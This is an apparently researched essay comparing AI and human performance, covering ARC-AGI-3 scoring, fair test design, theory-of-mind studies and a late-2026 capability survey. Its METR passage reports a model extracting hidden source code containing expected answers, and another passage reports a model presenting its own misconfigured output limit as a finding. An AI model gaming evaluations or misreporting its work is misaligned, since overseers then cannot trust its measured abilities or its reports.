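ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as the baseline. In April 2026, it switched to the median player. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest actions, and under the original, more demanding baseline this could ruin the score of someone who played well afterwards. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that very good results on some levels could make up for a weaker one. It estimated that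 the two changes together raised both human and AI scores by only half a percentage point.

However, the new baseline is the median of only the people who completed the level. Suppose that ten people try a level and four complete it, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The old baseline is 30. The new baseline is 40, because ARC Prize uses the higher count when there are two middle players. A system that takes 40 actions would have scored 56% under the old rule and scores 100% under the new one. It gets full marks for matching the person who came third out of ten, because the median leaves out the six who never finished.

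The baseline's point on the human range therefore varies by level. The sixth-place player sets the baseline if all ten people complete a level, but the second-place player sets it, as before, if only two or three do. Five of the public games had only two or three full solutions, so the new rule did not change the baseline on their final levels.

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, accuses ARC Prize of choosing its measure to guarantee high scores for people, and calls the contrast between "100%" for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking". That is too strong, given that ARC Prize published its rules and much of its data. But the criticism of the 100% is right. From the published charts, momom2 estimates that the average person would score between 40% and 80%.

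This can be checked for five public games with exactly ten attempts each, because ARC Prize lists how many levels each player completed. Even if those players had never wasted an action, the limit on scores for unfinished games would have kept their average to about 67%. Their real average would be lower, because many of them took more actions than the baseline. These five games were also easier than most, with a success rate of 56%, so an average participant would probably score well under 67% across all the games.

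### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the four leading AI systems that ARC Prize tested on the private games scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

In the first, which ARC Prize calls the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize uses it to compare models from different companies on the same terms. The second is an adapter for OpenAI's models, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the record of the game when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much these two settings matter. On the game cd82, no leading model had got past the first level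 in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with both settings on.

Depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the Standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher scores to the software around Astra. The headline overstates the adapter's role, because the adapter contains no strategy for the games. It lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, much as the people in San Francisco could remember what they were thinking a move earlier.

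Some harnesses contribute a strategy. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Models that had done badly without this help scored about 99% on the public games. ARC Prize doesn't accept results on the public games as evidence of progress, partly because developers can tailor a harness to them. In one of ARC Prize's early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but left it at 0% on bp35.

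With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 98.6%. It took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it took 51.7% fewer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, who called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

"Parity" understates the result if the comparison is with a typical participant. If 42 of every 100 people complete a level, and a system takes fewer actions than the median of those 42, it has outperformed the 58 who did not complete the level and at least 21 of those who did, or at least 79 in all. Even Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness may be above average for the people tested, because they could hardly have averaged more than 67% on five of the easier games. A chart with a human line at 100% would make that score look below average.

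Whether Astra outplays the best people is less clear. The baseline is not the best player's score. The total score also can't go above 100%, so it can't show how far ahead a system is. Even beating the best of about ten people who had a few minutes each would be a much smaller achievement than beating the world's best chess player.

Counting actions also leaves out thinking time and money. On cost, a typical person still beat the run that scored 99.9%. That run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its participants about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

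ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, even after machines learned to finish the games. It now accepts that Astra has passed the human baseline, and calls the result a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. But it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real situations. ARC Prize also thinks an AGI should be able to solve them in the Standard harness.

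Its definition of AGI sets a much higher standard than the games do, requiring a system to learn "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". If "a human" means any human, the system would have to learn languages as fast as the most gifted linguist and the violin as fast as the most gifted child, a pooled standard that no person could meet. If it means a typical human, Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 already exceed the standard for this one kind of skill.

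Later models have scored higher still, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3 (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). It did so with an adapter. In the Standard harness it scored 70.3%, behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 81.2% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. Most people rarely have such ideas, so a typical person may no longer be a useful standard.

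## Testing people and machines on equal terms

Even a claim that names the abilities, the people and the point on the human range can rest on a faulty comparison if the people and the machine were tested differently. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people and 20 AI models the same questions about pictures. Thirteen models outscored people who saw each picture for only 80 milliseconds, but only 6 outscored people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked. The machine's test conditions matter just as much, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

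### How solid the human score is

Many of the human scores in AI research rest on weak evidence. According to Romero and colleagues, a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues found small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, people and models tested on different sets of questions, and scores with no indication of uncertainty. Kang and colleagues found that, of 101 papers introducing image benchmarks, 52 gave no human score and another 28 gave one without the number of people tested. Only one paper mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The researchers may have tested people carefully, but the papers leave out the details readers would need to check.

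Kang and colleagues also ran their own tests, mostly with people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. For three benchmarks, they could compare their results with the makers' published human scores.

| Benchmark | Published human score | Paid online participants, question first and no time limit | Paid online participants, 80 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 89.5% | 87.5% | 66.5% |
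| MMVP | 95.7% | 82.5% | 65.1% |
| V* | 98.95% | 60.6% | 48.0% |

V* asks about small details in large pictures. Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% on it, not much above the 50% that guessing would give. A model that scored 80% would be far better than people by that figure, but far worse by the published one. The two human figures are only roughly comparable, because Kang and colleagues used 96 questions from each benchmark and cut every question to two options. But having fewer options makes questions easier, so it can't explain why their participants did worse. They probably did worse because the pictures were at most 6.7 inches wide on screen and they couldn't zoom in.

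A benchmark's answer key can also be a problem. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, mostly about social situations, morality and humour. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. People rated one remark, which defended someone for discussing an artist's work, 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average, but the official answer was "unsupportive". A model that gave all the official answers would appear superhuman at recognising support, even though it disagreed with most people about what counts as supportive.

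### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Psychologists distinguish competence, a person's underlying ability, from performance, what the person actually does on a test. Someone who misses a tiny detail because of the screen may still be able to answer questions about pictures. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argues that researchers routinely make this distinction for babies and animals but usually forget it for machines.

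Babies, for example, apparently expect things to fall. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface. Someone who only watched babies handle toys would miss this, because babies have poor control of their hands and drop toys as if they didn't know that things fall.

Firestone gives a similar example from the image-recognition programs of the 2010s, which would confidently label a meaningless pattern of grey bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". Few people would call it that. But the programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels, such as "bagel" and "school bus", and "grey bars" was not on the list. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from the same kind of list, they picked the program's label more often than chance would predict. The fixed list therefore explains at least some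 of the strangeness, and the programs' odd answers were weaker evidence of a difference from people than they seemed. The result doesn't show that the programs saw the pattern as people do.

Fair conditions can also confirm that an ability is missing. Researchers trained nine networks of this kind to judge relations between simple shapes. The networks easily learned whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same. Since they could handle the pictures and the way of answering in the first task, neither is a good explanation for their failure on the second.

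A test can be fair without being identical for people and machines. Firestone points out that psychologists who study reward give rats water and adults money, because dollars would mean nothing to a rat. Likewise, a model that reads only text may need a written version of a game that people play with cards. The tester then has to check that the written version isn't easier or harder than the original.

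In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the same distinction to language models. They use "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something unrelated to that ability may have caused it. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in long, nested sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better.

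Too little computation can have the same effect. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that had to complete a sentence about making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars. The sentence said that somebody had to buy larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what it was. After a few steps of internal processing the model favoured "jars", and after more steps it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Testing it only with fewer steps would have suggested that it lacked the necessary common sense.

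It is not always obvious which demands are irrelevant. Language models did well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABD, what does MNO become?", but got worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models had no general ability to see analogies. Defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which those models couldn't do reliably without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible, though they accept that people have to keep track of positions too. The failure is good evidence that the models couldn't solve unfamiliar letter puzzles unaided, but poor evidence that they couldn't see analogies. The defenders' explanation also needs to be tested, because otherwise they could explain away any failure. A tester can remove only the suspected obstacle, here by giving the model a tool for counting, and see whether the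 score recovers.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing an ability because the machine does the task differently from people. In their example, a program with a general method for addition could add even if no person had ever used that method, but a program that had only memorised a long list of sums could not, because it would fail on any sum that was not on the list. The ability depends on whether the method works on new cases, which a tester can check.

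### Passing a test without having the ability

In the early 1900s, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof was reacting to people's unintentional cues. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses the horse as a cautionary tale about AI in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

Language models can also pass a test in a way the horse could not, because their training text may include the test and its answers. Researchers call this contamination. A tester can guard against it by keeping the questions private, or check for it by writing new questions with the same logic but different details. If a model does worse on the new questions and people don't, the model had probably memorized some of the old ones.

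A model may also use a shortcut, which is a rule that happens to give the right answers on a particular test. A tester can catch this by changing a small detail so that the right answer changes. A model that relies on the shortcut will tend to give the old answer.

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* points out that many tasks can be done correctly in one way but incorrectly in many. A model that gets the answer right will therefore look human, and a test designed around human mistakes may never prompt the mistakes that only a model would make.

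### The case of theory of mind

Tests of theory of mind, the ability to understand other minds, have produced all of these errors. The classic example is the false-belief test, in which the test-taker might have to say where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved. In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models did about as well as children on such tests.

Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist, then made small changes to the test stories. In one standard story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman altered details so that the person would no longer be fooled, for instance by making the container transparent. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes many cases in which GPT-3.5 passed the original version but missed the difference in the altered one. The model seemed to be using a shortcut, so it was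 reasonable to doubt the earlier successes. However, GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and its failures are little evidence about current ones. Kosinski later tested models of increasing size and reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75% of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. He argued that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of better language skills.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, ran a much more careful comparison, with 1,907 people across all their experiments. The main set of tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, stories about complex social situations, and faux pas. About 50 people took each test, and each model took it in 15 separate chats. Both people and models got nearly everything right on false beliefs. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hints and the social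 stories. To check whether the models had seen the tests in training, they wrote new items for all the tests that were already public, and GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the originals.

GPT-4 did badly only on faux pas. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no. The GPT models usually replied that the story didn't give enough information. They said the speaker did know in only 2 of 349 responses. When Strachan and colleagues instead asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right. It could make the inference but had been too cautious to commit to it, which is the kind of failure Millière and Rathkopf warn about.

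Meta's LLaMA2-70B, the weakest of the three main models on most of the other tests, beat people on the faux pas test, with a perfect score in all but one run. But the correct answer to the test's key question is always no, so a system that assumes everybody is ignorant will score 100%. Follow-up tests suggested that LLaMA2 had this bias. It therefore passed without showing that it could make the required inference, which another model could make even though it failed the test.

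Strachan and colleagues also tried altered false-belief stories like Ullman's. The GPT models did poorly again, but so did people, with a sample of 757 failing on half of the alterations. Critics had assumed that anyone with a theory of mind would handle such changes easily, a mistake that a human baseline would have exposed. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation", meaning scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

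Passing false-belief tests wouldn't establish theory of mind in general. Ying and colleagues cite a review that found 220 tasks and measures of theory of mind in psychology, and false belief is only part of what these test.

More recent tests require a model to act on what others think, instead of answering questions about a story. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models in a text game. Characters move objects between containers and walk in and out of a room, and then one of them has to name what a container holds. The player can pass without losing points, or give up half a point to tell someone something or ask for information. Telling a teammate about a change is worth the half point if they missed it, but not if they already know.

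When models had to answer immediately, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the newest matched people at judging what others knew but not at noticing when they themselves had missed something. When they could reason in writing first, the best models were nearly perfect at both. Ackerman also lengthened the stories with either irrelevant events or extra changes in what the characters knew. For models that answered immediately, the irrelevant events had little consistent effect, but the extra changes made them do worse. This suggests that the models were tracking what the characters knew, since there is no obvious reason why only one kind of addition would disrupt superficial pattern-matching. The human baseline shows that people can play the game, but it included only ten people, all from online groups interested in AI alignment, so it doesn't show how well most people would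 do.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 251 people in two games against computer opponents that tried to predict their moves. In one, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. An older model, GPT-4.1, earned far less, but it did as well as people when prompted to predict the opponent's choice before making its own. In the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 did better than people against opponents at all three levels of sophistication, with the largest lead against the most sophisticated.

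The models had some advantages, however. People had three or four seconds to choose and saw each result briefly, while the models received a written history of the earlier moves, and GPT-5 could reason before answering. People might have done better with a notepad and a minute per move. So the result shows that GPT-5 outplayed people who were rushed and relying on memory, but not that it is better at reading opponents.

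*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) provides some evidence about how models solve these tasks, based on the internals of Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. One group of components tracks whether a representation, such as a belief or a photograph, differs from the current state of the world. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has machinery specifically for beliefs. Dismissing the ability just because the mechanism is general would be mechanistic chauvinism, but the finding is a good reason to test models on intentions and desires separately.

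### Whether a test measures the same thing in both

A test has "measurement invariance" if it measures the same thing in different groups. A mathematics test in English lacks it when given to both English and French students, because the French students' scores also depend on how well they read English. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that scores from people and language models are not comparable without measurement invariance.

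Personality questionnaires clearly don't test people and models on equal terms. Someone who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet", and in human samples the scores for such opposite statements correlate at −0.69 to −0.82. *GYROval* (2026) reports correlations of +0.61 to +0.81 in a study of 56 models and 29 questionnaires, which means that models that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite. Such response habits accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16% in people's. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that models' answers don't group into the five personality traits that human answers do, even when they look consistent by the usual statistics.

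Ability tests have right answers, so a habit of agreeing should distort the results less, although the faux pas test was an exception. But people and models may find different parts of a test hard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapted a working-memory test in which the player searches boxes for tokens without reopening any that are known to be empty. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models could always see their earlier moves, yet several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the pictures. A score of 0.6 on this test could therefore result from poor memory in a person and from trouble with pictures in a model.

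### Whether AI scores go together

Human cognitive abilities tend to correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold, so a person's level on one ability gives a rough estimate of their level on another. If two abilities correlate at 0.5 and someone is at the 98th percentile on one, the best guess for the other is about the 85th percentile. People make similar guesses about AI when they assume that a system that can do graduate-level physics must also be able to keep track of a shopping list.

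AI models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one study of 29 models in which the average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and another, by Ilić and Gignac, in which it was 0.73. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found an average of 0.82 across eight benchmarks. For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, a single component accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40 to 60% for people.

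Correlations between benchmark scores do not show that AI systems have more general intelligence than people do. Newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything their developers work on, so even unrelated skills correlate. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of different ages because both increase as children grow. Krakauer adds that models share much of their training text and that companies try to raise scores on known benchmarks. His five benchmarks are also narrow in scope, covering academic knowledge, mathematics and programming. In people too, similar tests correlate more strongly than varied ones.

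Krakauer partly allows for age by comparing models from the same period. On four benchmarks, the main component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that models have begun to specialise, which is possible, but four models are far too few to show it. With four models, the main component must account for at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks have nothing in common.

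Even a perfect correlation across models wouldn't support the guess about the shopping list, because it would only show how models rank against each other. The model that is best at physics might also be the best at keeping lists and still be worse at it than most people. Correlations also miss abilities that every model lacks or every person has. In Ackerman's game, for example, models that had to answer immediately all scored close to chance at noticing their own ignorance, and those scores were unrelated to their other scores. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy person. Testers therefore have to measure each ability separately in machines, but can use fewer tests for people.

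### A checklist for a fair test

- People: report how many took the test, how the researchers recruited them and what qualifications they had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks for all of this, along with any differences between the human test and the AI test.
- Instructions: give both sides the same explanation, examples and practice. If the format has to differ, have some people take the machine's version too.
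- Answer key: check it against what people actually answer, especially for questions about social life or morality. Make sure that always giving the same answer doesn't earn a high score.
- Attempts: allow both sides the same number. A system that succeeds 60% of the time on one attempt will succeed at least once in five attempts 99% of the time, if the attempts are independent.
- Time: state the limit for people and the amount of reasoning allowed for the machine. If either is tight, test some of them with more.
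- Tools: decide who may use notes, a record of earlier moves, a calculator, the web or a zoom button. A model that can reread everything should face people who can do so too, unless memory is what the test is for.
- Pay: reward correct answers, and check that the payment doesn't encourage people to give up on hard questions. Keep sessions short as well, because people tire and, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, algorithms don't.
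- Uncertainty: give a range for both sides. If 8 of 10 people solve a problem, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 49% to 94%, while for 80 of 100 the range is 71% to 87%. Run the machine several times too. Over three identical runs of the easy picture version of the box test, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38, so any one of those runs could have given almost any impression of it.

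## Reading the results: how much of human cognition AI systems cover in late 2026

Few of the results that AI companies published in late 2026 came with a human score, let alone one from a fair test. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its tables had columns for six AI models and none for people. Such tables show which model is best at a task, but readers who want to compare the models with people have to look elsewhere for a human baseline, and for several abilities they won't find an adequate one. For those abilities, the missing comparison doesn't mean that AI systems are worse than people.

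### Knowledge and mathematics

The best AI systems probably know more academic facts than any one person. Specialists average about 70% on the questions in their own subjects on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% across all the subjects, and that recent models from Anthropic and Google scored between 92.6% and 95.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and Astra 57.2%. Both had access to tools, so these scores don't measure memory alone. OpenAI gives no human score for the exam, but a person would have to be an expert in dozens of fields to come close without help.

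This lead is in knowledge that people have written down. These benchmarks don't cover other knowledge, such as which stair creaks or which colleague hates phone calls.

In mathematics, AI systems now prove theorems that no person had proved. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186, in a result that OpenAI released with the system. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, which had stood for more than 80 years.

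In November, a research system from the company Physical Superintelligence proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day of work, as Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*. The system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its new model solved two open problems in black hole physics before release. The model also took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

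On these problems, AI has gone further than any of the world's best mathematicians and physicists, who are the right people to compare it with. But mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, and there is no good human baseline for that.

### Reasoning about new problems

On unfamiliar puzzles with definite answers, the best systems do better than most of the people who have tried the same puzzles. Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are one example. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 95.0% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the average human participant solved at most 53%.

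Models do much worse when a problem has no definite answer. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning a research project or designing a chart, and grades the output by hand against the standard it expects of employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the key findings.

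An example from the previous round shows the kind of mistake that loses marks. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A careful research assistant would probably have suspected the limit first.

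Most adults would presumably fail Epoch's tasks too, so the results place the models below the staff of one specialised research organisation, not below people in general. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. No model passed any task, but Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. In October it dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Because such tasks are removed, the test can't show how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

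Older models were also uneven at producing new ideas. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 versions of 19 models on 155 scientific prompts, such as "Propose an experiment to detect a new fundamental force of nature", and counted the distinct, coherent ideas each produced. The stronger models produced many ideas for some prompts and very few for others, while the weaker models produced few throughout. Part of this difference comes from the higher counts themselves, which have no upper limit. A model that doubled its ideas on every prompt would also double its spread. The differences between fields are better evidence of unevenness. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on condensed matter physics and worse on nanoscience, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on neuroscience and worse on fundamental physics. But the study used another AI model as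 a judge and compared these models only with each other, so it doesn't show whether scientists are any less uneven.

### Language and perception

The best systems are probably well above a typical adult at reading and writing ordinary prose. *A Definition of AGI* had already given GPT-5 full marks for this. The best systems can also do some things with text that no person can. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model must reproduce a specified one of eight similar passages hidden in a very long text. Astra scored 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens (word fragments), where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 73.8%. A text of a million tokens is longer than *War and Peace*.

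It is much less clear how the systems compare with good professional writers, because judging writing takes taste and there is no agreed score. Even the ranking of models can depend on the task. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical work but prefers the cheaper Opus 5.5 for editing. This is only one writer's preference, but it is a reason not to infer writing ability from strength in mathematics.

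OpenAI's strongest perception results are for images of screens and documents. Astra found the right place on screenshots 92.7% of the time on the ScreenSpot-Pro test, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 0.84 at reading printed string quartets, on a scale where 1 is a perfect transcription, compared with 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most adults can't read a string quartet, so Astra reads music better than most adults, though not necessarily better than musicians.

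These results don't show how well Astra would do at everyday visual tasks, such as finding a matching sock in a full drawer. Human scores can also change a lot with screen size and viewing time, as Kang and colleagues' picture tests showed, so a fair comparison of everyday vision would need new tests of both Astra and people. OpenAI's tables have no results on hearing, touch or smell.

### Learning after training and remembering

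GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and much of the progress since then has been in keeping notes. When a long session filled the context window, earlier models continued from a summary they had written, which could lose details such as why a fix had failed. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. The system can therefore retrieve a requirement from much earlier in a session, even though the model itself hasn't learned it.

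Astra can also work out the rules of a small game within one session, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show. A new employee, however, goes on learning for months, and learning over weeks is important in almost every job. AI systems have not been measured on this ability, and OpenAI's tables include no test in which a system and a group of people learn the same skill over several weeks. Hong and colleagues provide only limited evidence. They gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's house style, and it produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer produced a clean and simple one. The designer had presumably worked in that style before, so this wasn't an equal test of learning.

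### Knowing what one doesn't know

AI models differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that lets models decline to answer. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. A rate of 59% means that for every 100 such questions, the model answered 59 wrongly and declined 41. The figures below come from two Artificial Analysis reports, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

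| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A low rate is not enough to show good self-knowledge, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. A high rate can also go with few mistakes. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest makes about 12 mistakes. A model that answers only 20 correctly and gives wrong answers to 11% of the rest makes about 9, but it is far less useful. Still, rates vary too much between systems, from 4% to 59%, to conclude that AI systems in general can't hold back when they are unsure.

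In one OpenAI evaluation, Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate what it could do. But the models in Epoch's November test preferred their own output to better work by people. People overrate their own work too, and these figures don't measure by how much, so they don't show whether AI systems judge themselves better or worse than people do.

### Planning and carrying out long tasks

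METR measures how well an AI system handles long tasks by the system's 50% time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. If a system completes half of the tasks that take an engineer four hours, its horizon is four hours, even if it needs only minutes for each task.

METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. The full title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

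One reason is that measuring human performance is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Some of the new METR tasks have only an estimate of how long people would need, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time horizon based on such estimates is less certain than one based on measured human times.

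Cheating also makes results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model broke the rules. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. Counting such runs as successes makes the horizon too long, but counting them as failures may make it too short, because the model might have been able to do some of the tasks without cheating.

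The tasks that METR can score automatically also make the models look more capable than they are. In METR's update, models did poorly on tasks that call for judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In a separate assessment, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but doubted that it could fully automate AI research.

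Data from AI companies support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with figures on AI performance in research work at OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the charts are wrong. A more modest conclusion is that a time horizon is specific to a type of task, so a system may complete well-defined programming work that takes a person a week but fail at loosely defined research that takes an afternoon.

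### Understanding other people

Evidence on social understanding is thinner and mostly older. On written tests of inferring what other people know or believe, the best models already scored close to perfect or about as well as the people tested, though some of the human samples were tiny. OpenAI says that Astra fills in routine gaps in a user's instructions and asks a question when the answer could change the result. That takes some grasp of what another person wants, but OpenAI doesn't compare Astra with a human assistant.

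Much of social life also happens in real time and in groups. A waiter can often tell from across a room that a couple are arguing and should be left alone. Scores on false-belief stories don't show whether an AI system has that ability, and the late-2026 results described here don't compare AI systems with humans on it.

### Moving and handling objects

General-purpose models have recently begun to control robots fairly well. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's announcement that Fable 5.2 has improved even on robotics tasks outside its training. In Anthropic's video, robots controlled by the model solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture. On RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a system controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images, Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically for robots, as well as the other leading models that used the same harness.

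These results compare robots only with other machines. A video doesn't show how many attempts failed, and a robot that succeeds in simulation may fail with real objects. People are probably still far ahead at ordinary manual work, since most six-year-olds can unscrew a bottle cap, but the published results don't measure the gap.

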